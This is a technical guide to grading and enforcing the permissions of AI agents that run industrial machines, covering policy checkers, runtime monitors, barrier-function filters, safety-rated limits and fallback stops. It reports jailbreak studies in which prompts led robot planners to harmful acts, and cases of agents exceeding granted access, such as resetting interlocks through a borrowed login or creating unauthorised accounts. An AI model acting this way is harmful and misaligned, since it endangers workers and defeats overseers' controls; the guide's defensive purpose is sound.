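Changing the press force and driving among workers can both cause harm quickly, but only the change of force is rated "with approval". A technician can take as long as necessary to check the requested force before the next stroke. With driving, the danger arises during the trip, when somebody steps out from behind a pallet, so approval at the start wouldn't prevent it. Despite the ban, the assessor can still allow speeds above 0.3 m/s by adding a row for driving at 1.5 m/s in an empty aisle, provided that the scanner can detect people far enough away and the safety controller slows the robot when a person comes into range.

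When an interlock has stopped a press, the agent may request a reset, but a person at the press carries it out. The press can wait, and somebody has to look inside it before resetting it, which a supervisor approving the request from another building cannot do.

The rules should also state what the robot does when a permission lapses. When a person enters the aisle, the robot can stop where it is. When permission to load the press lapses while the arm is inside, the robot should withdraw the arm if the path is clear, rather than freeze. Mondaq recommends specifying each permission's object, purpose, parameter range, duration and conditions for revocation, with separate permissions for maintenance, normal operation and emergencies. Temporary permissions should expire when the task ends. Otherwise, if a technician lets the robot move inside the open press for calibration on Monday, it will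 still have permission to do so on Tuesday.

### Why the model does not get a grade

The table gives driving forward two different grades, although the same model sends both commands. STPA accounts for such differences by always including the circumstances in the description of an unsafe command. For example, "the planner starts the press" describes the robot's normal work, and it describes a hazard only when "while the arm is inside" is added.

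Mondaq points out that the same model has different tasks, surroundings and consequences of error in a home, a hospital and a factory. Approving the model once for use in every robot would be much less work, but it would miss these differences. Mondaq also notes that registering a model with the Chinese authorities doesn't show that the finished machine meets its obligations. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) adds that many agents in an organisation may share one foundation model, and therefore its weaknesses, so each instance needs its own authorisation and monitoring.

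Each grade should apply only to a specific model version, tool, floor and set of people present. The model version matters because a planner that confuses two presses should have less freedom than one that never has. A better model may justify moving an action from "with approval" to "alone", but it can't justify letting the agent disable a guard, because the reason for forbidding that doesn't depend on how often the model makes mistakes.

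### What the existing scales grade

The best-known scale of automation comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT in 1978. It has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7, the computer acts and then tells the human. A veto is useful only if the human has time to use it, which may be true for a reactor that allows fifteen minutes but not for a robot that must act within a quarter of a second.

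Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in 2000. They divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level. This fits machines quite well, since an agent can read the press's sensors and analyse wear fully automatically while a technician decides on the new force. They also advise designers to consider the consequences of a wrong action when choosing a level. However, driving at 0.3 m/s gets the same levels at all four stages as driving at 1.5 m/s.

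For cars, the engineering association SAE International defines levels 0 to 5 according to who does the driving and who has to respond when the driving system fails. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over on request, and at level 4, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state) by itself. The level applies to a driving feature within its operating domain, so one car can have features at several levels. The level is not a safety rating, and a badly designed feature can still be level 4.

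*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. This distinction helps answer a supplier who argues that a new model is now good enough to work alone.

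The essay's proposed test for autonomy is hard to reconcile with that claim. Evaluators first run the agent without any help, then add user involvement until it reaches a set score. The least involvement it needs to reach that score determines its autonomy level. An agent that could do the job alone would then rank as fully autonomous even if its designers had made it ask for approval, so the test largely measures capability. The order is also wrong for heavy machinery, where testers should start with the most supervision and reduce it. The essay's example is a research assistant that writes a report, and a failed first attempt at that does little harm.

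### China's three kinds of decision

On May 8, 2026, China's internet regulator, planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) quotes a definition of agents as systems that perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute, and that are merging with the physical world. This definition is broad enough to include robots. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions had brought risks including unauthorised actions and loss of control.

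Point 6 of the Opinions comes closest to grading permissions. In the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it calls for clear boundaries between "decisions reserved exclusively for users, decisions requiring user authorization, and autonomous agent decisions". It also calls for users to keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them. The agent must not exceed what the user has authorised.

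These three kinds of decision match the three grades fairly closely, except that the Opinions frame them around the user. In a factory, the user is presumably the company or the operator who assigns the job, while the person at risk may be a cleaner in the aisle who never authorised anything. The Opinions also have no class for actions that nobody should take during production. Disabling a guard would fall under "reserved for users", which would wrongly allow a shift manager who is behind schedule to approve it.

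The Opinions do not have the force of a statute. The Mondaq article on the new rules describes them as a policy document, and point 6 does not assign specific actions to classes or set a penalty. They could lead to more binding rules. According to Geopolitechs' translation, the authorities are to decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors and key industries, and can require filing, testing and recalls there under existing law. The Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but the list does not include manufacturing.

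Legislation may follow. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI law, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. 中金在线's November 2026 commentary, *划界立规引导AI健康发展*, describes a separate notice from the industry ministry on network access for devices with built-in agents. The notice covers the AI inside a device as well as the hardware. A factory in China already has duties under product-quality and work-safety law, and those duties matter more to the press robot today than point 6 does.

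Applying all five schemes to one action makes the differences clearer. Here a technician approves a new press force and the agent then sets it:

| Scheme | What it grades | Result for the press force |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How far the computer decides and acts | Level 5 of 10 |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Four stages of a task separately | Level 5 for choosing the action, higher for the other stages |
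| SAE | Who drives and who responds to a failure | None, as it covers only driving |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Level 4, approver |
| Implementation Opinions | Who holds the decision | Requires user authorisation |

The results would be the same even if the new force were high enough to shatter the tool. These schemes describe how people and machines share a decision. That is worth recording, but severity and time to harm have to come from the hazard analysis.

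### How sensible grades go wrong

Suppose the agent in the process plant may change the reactor's temperature setpoint on its own by up to five degrees at a time. Eight permitted increases could take the reactor from 180 °C to 220 °C. In this case, the permission should instead limit the setpoint to a fixed range, such as 175 °C to 185 °C.

Combinations of different actions are harder to catch. The robot may be allowed to reach into the press while the interlock holds the press open, and a maintenance agent may be allowed to switch the press to a diagnostic mode. If that mode suspends the interlock, the two permitted actions together put the arm under a live press. Thirty commands make 435 possible pairs and 4,060 sets of three, even ignoring order and a second agent, which is more than any team will check. It is more practical to forbid the dangerous state itself, such as "arm inside and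 press able to close", whatever steps led to it. STPA helps because it starts from hazards, which are states, and works back to the commands.

An agent can also get permissions from an account created for a person. Integrators are often in a hurry, and the quickest way to connect a robot to a press is to give the robot's agent a technician's login. That login allows interlock resets, because a technician can look inside the press first. The agent can now reset interlocks too, although the grading table forbids it and nobody decided to allow it. The Mondaq article on the new rules describes a similar case in an office, in which an administrator's agent keeps a login key in its memory and an ordinary user induces it to create an unauthorised account.

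Singapore's framework recommends giving each agent its own identity, recording on whose behalf it acts, and never giving it more access than its human user has. That access limit is too generous for an agent controlling a machine, because a technician's permissions are meant for someone with eyes, hands and training. They are the most the agent could ever have, and the grades will usually be much stricter.

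If a robot requests approval once a minute, the person answering will soon agree without reading the requests. Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, which sorts office and IT actions by risk and reversibility, warns that too many approval requests cause alert fatigue and lead people to approve mechanically. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists rubber-stamping as an open problem and raises the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. According to the same essay, an agent that needs only a simple approval to act carries much the same risk as one that needs none.

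"With approval" should therefore be the rarest of the three grades, although it is a tempting compromise. The assessor can let the agent act alone on routine requests within a narrow range, and move requests that nobody can judge remotely to "not at all". For the rest, according to the embodied-AI article on Mondaq, confirmation is a real control only if the person can see the key information, understand the consequences and refuse. A button marked "Continue?" is not enough, because the technician at the press needs to see the current and requested force, the part, the tool's rating and the reason for the change. If nobody answers, the force stays as it is.

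A month without incidents under one permission grade is weak evidence for moving the agent to a less restrictive one. Suppose a robot makes 4,400 trips in a month without an incident, and the manager proposes to let it drive at full speed among workers. It made those trips under the old grade, at 0.3 m/s or in empty aisles, so they provide no information about driving at full speed among workers. Similarly, a month without bad press settings is weak evidence for dropping approval if a technician corrected several requests during that month. The number of rejected requests is more informative, but even if it is zero, the technician may have stopped reading the requests.

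### Fixed or changing grades

The simplest arrangement is to give each action one fixed grade, strict enough for the worst conditions at the site. Workers can learn what to expect from such a robot, and testers have only one set of limits to check. But limits that strict can make the job impossible. If the aisle is 30 metres long, the robot takes 100 seconds to drive along it at 0.3 m/s and 20 seconds at 1.5 m/s. At the lower speed, forty trips would take over 66 minutes, so the robot could not do a job that requires forty trips an hour. A site that adopts an unworkable limit tends to raise it later for all conditions, including the bad ones.

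Grades that change with conditions avoid this, but they depend on who or what decides that the conditions hold. If the planner's own cameras are used to determine that the aisle is empty, the agent in effect sets its own grade, and an error that makes it miss a worker also allows it to speed up. The signal that the aisle is empty should come from the safety scanner or from sensors in the aisle. A model's stated confidence is no substitute for that signal, and Mondaq advises against using it as the sole basis for a high-risk action.

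Grades that change with conditions also multiply the work of testing. Five conditions that can each be true or false give 32 combinations, and the robot can switch between them in the middle of a movement. With the brakes assumed above, a robot needs 0.8 seconds and 72 centimetres to slow from 1.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s, and it exceeds the lower limit during that time. The higher limit therefore has to end early enough for the robot to slow down before a person is close.

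Most sites would do better with a short table of grades, fixed in advance, where the row that applies depends on a few independently measured conditions. The press robot would need two rows for driving, one for an empty aisle and one for everything else, including a scanner that has stopped reporting. Any doubtful signal should immediately and automatically move the robot to the stricter row. It can also return to the looser row automatically once the scanner has shown an empty aisle for several seconds.

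Adding a looser row is different, because it permits something that nobody has assessed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a similar division for its autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would set the maximum level of autonomy for an agent with a given specification in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. At the press, even a small change can require a new assessment. A new gripper that sticks out ten centimetres further brings the robot that much closer to the worker, even though the model and its commands stay the same.

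## Enforcing the limits outside the AI model

A grade such as "not at all" has no effect unless something stops the agent from taking the action. An assessor can't rely on a rule written into the model's prompt, such as "never reset the interlock", although this is the easiest approach and many developers start with it.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

A language model processes an instruction as input text. The instruction makes a forbidden command less likely, but if the model produces the command anyway, the software will send it. In IS-Bench, GPT-4o sometimes broke safety conditions that its prompt stated exactly. People have also used prompts to make robots controlled by language models carry out harmful acts that the models would normally refuse.

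A real limit holds whatever the model puts out. It needs a component outside the model that either receives every command first or can stop the machine directly, and the model must have no way of changing that component. Four kinds are common, and most machines need more than one:

| Layer | What it examines | When it acts | Example on the press robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check | The proposed action and its context | Before the action starts | Rejects "reset interlock" |
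| Runtime monitor with a backup controller | The measured physical state | Several times a second or more | Brakes while the robot can still stop in time |
| Barrier-function filter | The physical state and each motion command | Every control cycle | Slows the robot gradually as it nears a worker |
| Safety-rated limit | One or two quantities, such as speed | Within milliseconds | Cuts the drive power above a fixed speed |

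### Checking each proposed action

A policy check compares each proposed action with written rules, such as the table of permission grades, before anything moves. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version. The agent can only request skills from a fixed set, such as grasping an object, and cannot command motors. Each skill has a file listing the permissions it needs, its risk level and the environments where it may run. The checker first determines whether the skill is allowed in the current environment, then examines the force, speed and location in the request. It can allow the request, reject it, refer it to a person, or modify it, for instance by lowering the speed when people are in the room.

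The team tested this on a simulated arm with a mobile base, in 1,000 trials per method. Half of the trials included an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone. The checker intercepted 96.2% of these actions, compared with 59.5% for fixed rules that ignored context. It rejected none of the 493 legitimate requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect false rejections in practice. They did not measure the share of tasks the robot completed, so the checker's effect on its work is unknown.

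Qin and colleagues also prove that no request can bypass the checker, but the proof assumes that the machinery accepts commands only from the checker. A robot's agent that also holds a technician's login to the press breaks that assumption. Speed is less of a concern, because the check took under a microsecond in simulation. They expect message passing on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds per call, which is below an arm's typical control cycle of 1 to 10 milliseconds.

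*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a checker of this kind in which a second language model derives the specific rules from the scene, so that people don't have to write them in advance. RoboGuard starts with three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. While the robot works, the second model receives these rules, a description of the robot, and a map of the objects, people and areas around it. It reasons step by step about what each rule implies in that setting, for example that the robot must not drive to where a person is standing. It writes the result as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "never enter region 3". A conventional program then compares the planner's proposed steps with the formula and blocks any plan that breaks it. The second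 model never receives the user's instructions, so they cannot directly influence the rules it writes.

The planner under test used GPT-4o. Ravichandran and colleagues chose seven kinds of harmful task, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander, and worded each in ten ways. They ran all 70 requests in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack method, then ran a smaller version of the test on a real wheeled robot.

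| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request made openly, simulation | 1.3% succeeded | 0.2% |
| Strongest attack prepared without access to the guard, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack with full access to the guard's internal state, simulation | Not measured | 5.2% |
| Attack on the real robot | 100% | 0% |
| Safe tasks, simulation and real robot | 100% completed | 100% |

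A model's own refusals can be very misleading. In the first row, the unguarded planner refused nearly every open request but complied with more than nine in ten under attack.

The real-robot result is based on 35 harmful requests, none of which succeeded. Even if all 35 were independent, the true success rate could still be up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. The test also included only ten safe tasks, all of which involved finding objects or inspecting harmless areas. The perfect score on these tasks is therefore little evidence of how much the safeguards would interfere with a robot that normally works close to people and machinery.

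RoboGuard's conventional program always enforces the formula it receives, so failures occur when the second model writes the wrong one, for instance because it didn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon. In the simulated office building, removing that model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because it cannot write a rule about a worker who isn't on the map.

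### Handing control to a simpler controller

A policy check approves an action before it starts, but conditions can change while the machine is moving. A runtime monitor therefore measures the physical state during the movement and can block or replace commands.

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and logic that switches between them. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the same idea because its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated and its backup used control laws from the older 747.

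The complex controller may run the machine as long as the simple one could still recover from the current state. On the press robot, the simple controller could brake in a straight line. With the braking assumed earlier, it needs 75 centimetres to stop from 1.5 m/s. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the robot can travel another 15 centimetres between checks, so the monitor has to switch controllers when an obstacle is still 90 centimetres away. Any delay in the brakes adds to that distance. To verify this, engineers only need to analyse the scanner, the switching logic and the brakes, not the planner. They can replace the planner without repeating the analysis, provided the robot's loads and speeds stay the same.

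However, the simple controller usually can't do the robot's normal work, so if the switching logic is too cautious, the robot will spend much of its shift braking. The logic also won't switch if a dirty scanner fails to detect the worker.

Qin and colleagues also tested a runtime monitor by introducing faults during permitted actions, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The robot continued unsafely every time without monitoring and in 22.2% of cases with the monitor. The monitor detected 61.3% of the violations overall but only 24.8% of those involving people, mainly because it responded to people in just one of its four environment settings, the one for shared spaces. This would be unacceptable in the aisle, where the monitor has to detect whether anyone is there.

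These detection rates come from a simulation that drew each detection at random, not from a real sensor. Qin and colleagues set the probability for each environment, and it averaged 60%. When they set it to 100%, the monitor detected 96.4% of violations and unsafe continuation fell to zero. A factory would want to know the false-alarm rate before choosing that setting, but they do not report it.

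Their comparison also puts RoboGuard at a disadvantage. They rebuilt it as a check that runs only before an action, and this version detected no violations during execution. The original keeps checking plans as its map changes. In one test on a real robot, it had no rule about people at first, but it discovered a person on the way and then blocked the collision. Even the original would not detect a gripper squeezing too hard.

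### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch to full braking is abrupt, and often a small correction would have been enough. Control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and other control engineers developed in their current form during the 2010s, make such corrections possible. Engineers define a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive or zero in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. A filter then accepts a command only if

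d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α · *h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* would change under the command, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. When the machine is far from danger, *h* is large and is allowed to fall quickly. As *h* nears zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero, so the machine never crosses into the unsafe states. If the model's command violates the inequality, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

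Suppose the press robot is driving towards a worker who is standing still. Let *d* be the distance to the worker, *v* the robot's speed and *b* its strongest braking, 1.5 m/s². The robot can still stop in time as long as

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) ≥ 0

If the model commands an acceleration *u*, the distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *u*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *v* · *u*/*b*. Inserting this into the inequality and solving for *u* gives

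*u* ≤ *b* · (α · *h*/*v* − 1)

For a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s, with α set to 1 per second, the filter works like this:

| Distance to the worker | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration | If the model asks to hold the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.25 m | 0.75 m/s² | No change |
| 2.25 m | 1.5 m | 0 | No change |
| 1.5 m | 0.75 m | −0.75 m/s² | Brakes at half strength |
| 0.75 m | 0 | −1.5 m/s² | Brakes at full strength |

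In an ordinary approach, the robot would start slowing at 2.25 metres and never reach the last row at full speed. That row applies when somebody steps out directly in front of the robot. A real filter would also measure *d* to a point some distance short of the worker.

The guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind *h* hold, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says of formal guarantees in general. If the worker is walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, *h* is only 0.75 metres when they are three metres apart, and the robot should already be braking at about 1.1 m/s². A filter that assumes people stand still would let it accelerate at that moment. On an oily floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop instead of 0.75, and unless the engineers allowed for this in *b*, the inequality no longer protects anyone.

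Barriers can also conflict. If a worker is in front of the robot and a forklift is close behind, there may be no command that satisfies both inequalities, so the engineers have to decide in advance which one takes priority.

Barrier functions suit some AI models for which a policy check works poorly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their checker needs separate, named skills. Some robot models turn camera images straight into continuous movement, so there is no named skill to approve or reject. For these models, the limits have to apply to the movement itself, such as the speed of the hand or the space it may enter.

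### Limits in wiring and safety-rated hardware

The lowest layer limits the machine regardless of what the agent plans. On the press, a switch on the guard can be part of the circuit that enables the stroke, so no network message can start the press while the guard is open, whether it comes from the agent, a technician or an intruder. On the robot, two separate channels can measure the wheel speed and cut the drive torque if either reading is too high. Mechanical stops or safety-rated position limits can confine the arm to part of its reach.

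Limits on force depend on the body part at risk. Feng and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that work beside people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy the body can tolerate. When a robot clamps a body part, the limit is 65 newtons for the face and 140 newtons for the hand. A press exerts thousands of times these forces, so it needs a guard, while a light arm can have a force limit.

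These limits are reliable because they are simple. The planner's own limit should normally be somewhat lower than the safety limit. If both are set to 1.5 m/s, every slight overshoot will trigger a stop, and someone will soon ask to raise the safety limit.

### Dangerous failures per hour

"Safety-rated" means that engineers have shown the function to reach a stated reliability. Two common scales are the four safety integrity levels (SIL) in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and the five performance levels (PL), from a to e, in ISO 13849-1, which covers machinery. For functions that work continuously or often, both scales set bounds on the average number of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect anyone, whether or not somebody is hurt.

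| Dangerous failures per hour | Integrity level | Performance level | At the upper bound, one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a | 1.1 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | c | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | None | 11,400 years |

The figures in years assume continuous operation. Industrial robots have traditionally needed performance level d (PL d) for their main safety functions. A supplier can't claim a level from the failure rate alone, because the standards also require fault detection, a controlled development process and, at the higher levels, usually redundant channels.

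A learned model fits this scheme badly. The hourly figures come mostly from hardware that fails at random, and manufacturers know roughly how often a relay or sensor fails. A model's errors are systematic. If a certain angle and lighting make it confuse two presses, it will tend to confuse them whenever those conditions return, so its hourly error rate depends on the site as much as on the model. Engineers deal with systematic errors in conventional software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can trace "recognise a person behind a pallet" to particular weights in a neural network.

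Testing can't easily show that a model's dangerous failures are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that a model has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a developer would need to run it for about three million hours without one. That would take 342 years with one robot running continuously, and the developer would have to start again with each new version of the model.

The policy checker from *Harnessing Embodied Agents* missed 3.8% of unauthorised actions. If every miss were dangerous, the agent could attempt only one unauthorised action every 38,000 hours (more than four years) for the agent and checker together to stay below one dangerous failure per million hours.

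The practical approach is usually to leave the AI model without a safety rating and put a safety-rated function around it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, covers both this arrangement and the use of AI inside a safety function.

### Separating safety from control in a plant

Process plants have worked this way for decades. IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industries, distinguishes the ordinary control system from the safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. The control system must be separate enough that its faults cannot compromise the safety system. In the reactor example, the safety system would have its own thermometer, logic and steam valve. The agent could change the setpoint between 175 °C and 185 °C, and the control system would reject any other value. If those controls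 failed, the safety system would still close its valve at, say, 200 °C, early enough to keep the reactor below 210 °C, where damage begins.

For protection that acts only occasionally, the integrity levels limit the probability that it fails when needed. At SIL 2 this is between one in 1,000 and one in 100. The risk of an accident also depends on how often the agent triggers the safety system, so the system does not by itself make the agent's mistakes harmless, as a supplier may argue. With a failure probability of one in 100, a reactor that reaches the limit once every ten years would have an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the agent drives it to the limit every month, it would have one about every eight years.

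The most direct official advice on AI in such plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other security agencies and bodies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

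CISA also advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Every AI-run process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should define the thresholds for switching. The agencies note that AI systems may not meet the timing requirements or safety certifications needed in such plants, and that current AI standards are mostly written for office IT.

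CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. This works well for a model that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, but it is difficult to apply to an agent that changes setpoints, because the agent has to send commands into the plant. The best a plant can do is to make that connection very narrow, for example by using one channel that accepts a single number within a fixed range.

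Google had already built some of these safeguards in the 2010s. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), an algorithm first recommended cooling settings to data-centre managers, who decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the company let it control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the operators had found it too much work to carry out the recommendations by hand.

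Every five minutes, the cloud-based system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and sent its chosen settings to the data centre. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, some of which depend more on the AI than others. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, but the AI estimated that confidence itself. The data centre's local control system gave stronger protection by checking each instruction against its own limits. If the AI violated a constraint, control passed smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch off AI control at any time, and conventional rules would then run the cooling, much as the simple controller takes over in Simplex.

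Google gave up some of the possible savings by confining the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the earlier baseline rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google reported these figures itself and did not say in the post how often the local system rejected an instruction. Cooling changes slowly enough for a five-minute cycle, but the same design would be useless for a robot that has a quarter of a second to brake.

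### Safe motion towards a harmful goal

Barrier filters and safety-rated limits constrain distances, speeds and forces. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that dependable control cannot determine whether a goal is appropriate or authorised. For example, one task in the RoboGuard tests is to block an emergency exit. A robot can do this slowly, without touching anybody or violating any limit on its motion.

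Engineers can define many hazards in advance as geometric limits. For example, they can mark the floor in front of an exit as a zone where the robot may not stop, and enforce this with a simple position check. This method covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. RoboGuard can also cover hazards that nobody listed, but it relies on a language model, which can make errors.

Limits on motion also reduce the harm a robot can do, whatever its goal is. At 0.3 m/s, the press robot has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at full speed, so a bad plan is much less likely to injure anyone. Slow movement doesn't help when the danger comes from the object being moved, such as when a robot gently places a can of solvent beside a heater.

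These filters do have the gaps that the objection describes, but that isn't a reason to do without them. A sensible compromise is to let a learned check forbid an action or tighten a limit, but never relax one. The rated functions then still work as before if the check misses something, and an unnecessary intervention mostly just delays the robot.

### What an assessor checks

The assessor should trace which sensors, computers, power supplies and networks each layer shares with the agent. On the real robot in the RoboGuard tests, the planner and the guard relied on the same map, and both used GPT-4o. Neither could have accounted for a person missing from the map. Multiplying the error rates of two such layers would greatly overstate the protection they provide, because it assumes that they fail independently.

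Response time runs from the moment the hazard appears until the machine has stopped or slowed enough. Suppose the press robot's scanner, controller and brakes together take 0.3 seconds before the robot starts to slow. If the robot is moving at full speed and a worker is approaching at 1.5 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 0.9 metres in that time and by another 2.25 metres while the robot brakes. The total is 3.15 metres, so a scanner that detects people at three metres is 15 centimetres short.

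To check coverage, the assessor can name the layer that blocks each unsafe command in the hazard analysis. A start command to the press, for instance, has to be blocked by a layer other than the robot's safety controller. It's also worth sending each forbidden command by every available route, including the press's own network port, because a policy check only covers the commands that reach it.

Assessors should also count false interventions. CISA recommends comparing false positives with how often real problems occur. A monitor that checks once a second and is wrong once in 10,000 checks will raise between eight and nine false alarms a day. If a real hazard occurs once a month, workers will see about 260 false alarms for each real one, and they'll probably look for a way to switch the monitor off.

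Finally, the assessor needs to know who can change the limits. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where a physical key switch that should have blocked reprogramming had been left in the wrong position. Limits can also change less obviously, through a different environment setting in the policy checker, a new value for α or *b* in the barrier filter, or a software update from the supplier. The agent's account should have no write access to any of these. When a person changes one, the record should show who made the change, who approved it, and the old and new values.

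## Stopping safely when the agent fails or is cut off

When a monitor overrides the agent or the agent's computer crashes, the machine is often still moving, hot or holding something heavy. An abnormal termination is any unplanned end of the agent's control: a computer crash, a timeout, a lost connection, a sensor fault, a protective intervention or an emergency stop. For each, the assessor needs to know how the machine detects it, how long detection takes, and what the machine does next.

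### Detecting a failure

For the press robot, a reasonable set of answers might be:

| Event | How the robot detects it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The planner crashes or freezes | Its regular signal stops | Withdraws the arm from the press, parks and calls a person |
| A command arrives late | The command carries an expiry time | Discards the command and requests a new one |
| The network fails | No message for 0.3 seconds | Drives slowly to the nearest parking bay if the aisle is empty |
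| A camera freezes | The picture is older than the limit | Stops the arm and keeps holding the part |
| The safety scanner fails or gets dirty | The scanner's self-test | Brakes at once and stays there |
| A person comes too close | The scanner | Brakes, and continues when the aisle is clear |
| Somebody presses the emergency stop | The button opens a circuit | Brakes, cuts the motor power and waits for a person |

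The responses differ because each failure leaves different equipment working. If the cloud planner fails, the robot still has its scanner, brakes and onboard navigation, so it can leave the press and park. If the scanner fails, the robot has no protection for people, so it shouldn't drive even two metres to a parking bay. The fallback also must not depend on the part that has failed. For example, a robot that has to download its route to the parking bay can't do so when the network is down.

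A watchdog is a timer that triggers a fallback when an expected signal does not arrive in time. Suppose the planner sends a short "still running" message ten times a second, and the network loses one message in 1,000. A watchdog that reacts to the first missing message would stop the robot 36 times an hour. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, and the losses are independent, it would raise a false alarm only about once in three years. But waiting for three messages takes 0.3 seconds, during which the robot travels 45 centimetres at full speed. Real networks also tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when the robot drives behind a metal rack, so false alarms would be far more frequent than once in three years.

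The signal also has to come from the planner itself. Many programs send it from a separate routine, which can keep running after the planner has frozen. It's better if the planner sends the signal only after completing a full planning cycle. Alternatively, the watchdog can send a changing number that the planner must process and return correctly.

Old data are harder to detect than missing data. A faulty camera driver may keep delivering its last picture, which could show an empty aisle after someone has walked into it. Each measurement should therefore carry the time the sensor took it, not the time it arrived, and the robot should discard it after a fixed age. This age limit depends on speed. If the robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 16 centimetres in 50 milliseconds and by 6.2 metres in two seconds.

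Health checks can find faults such as a hot motor, a weak battery or worn brakes before they cause a failure. A brake test at the start of each shift is particularly useful because it gives a measured stopping distance to use instead of the manual's figure. But a check that runs every ten minutes can leave a fault undiscovered for nearly that long, so it can't replace a watchdog for faults that could injure someone within seconds.

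### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describes the same three from NFPA 79, the American counterpart. They differ in what happens to the power that drives the machine:

| Category | Power to the motors | On the press robot | Main weakness |
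|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Spring-loaded brakes clamp the wheels and joints | Nothing controls the path, and a load can swing or slip |
| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then cut | The motors brake in a straight line, then the brakes hold | The motors and their electronics must still work |
| 2 | Stays on | The motors brake and then hold the arm in position | A later fault could set the arm moving again |

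A Category 0 stop is the simplest kind, but not always the quickest. A heavy flywheel without a brake can keep turning for minutes after the power is cut, whereas its motor, if still powered, could stop it in seconds.

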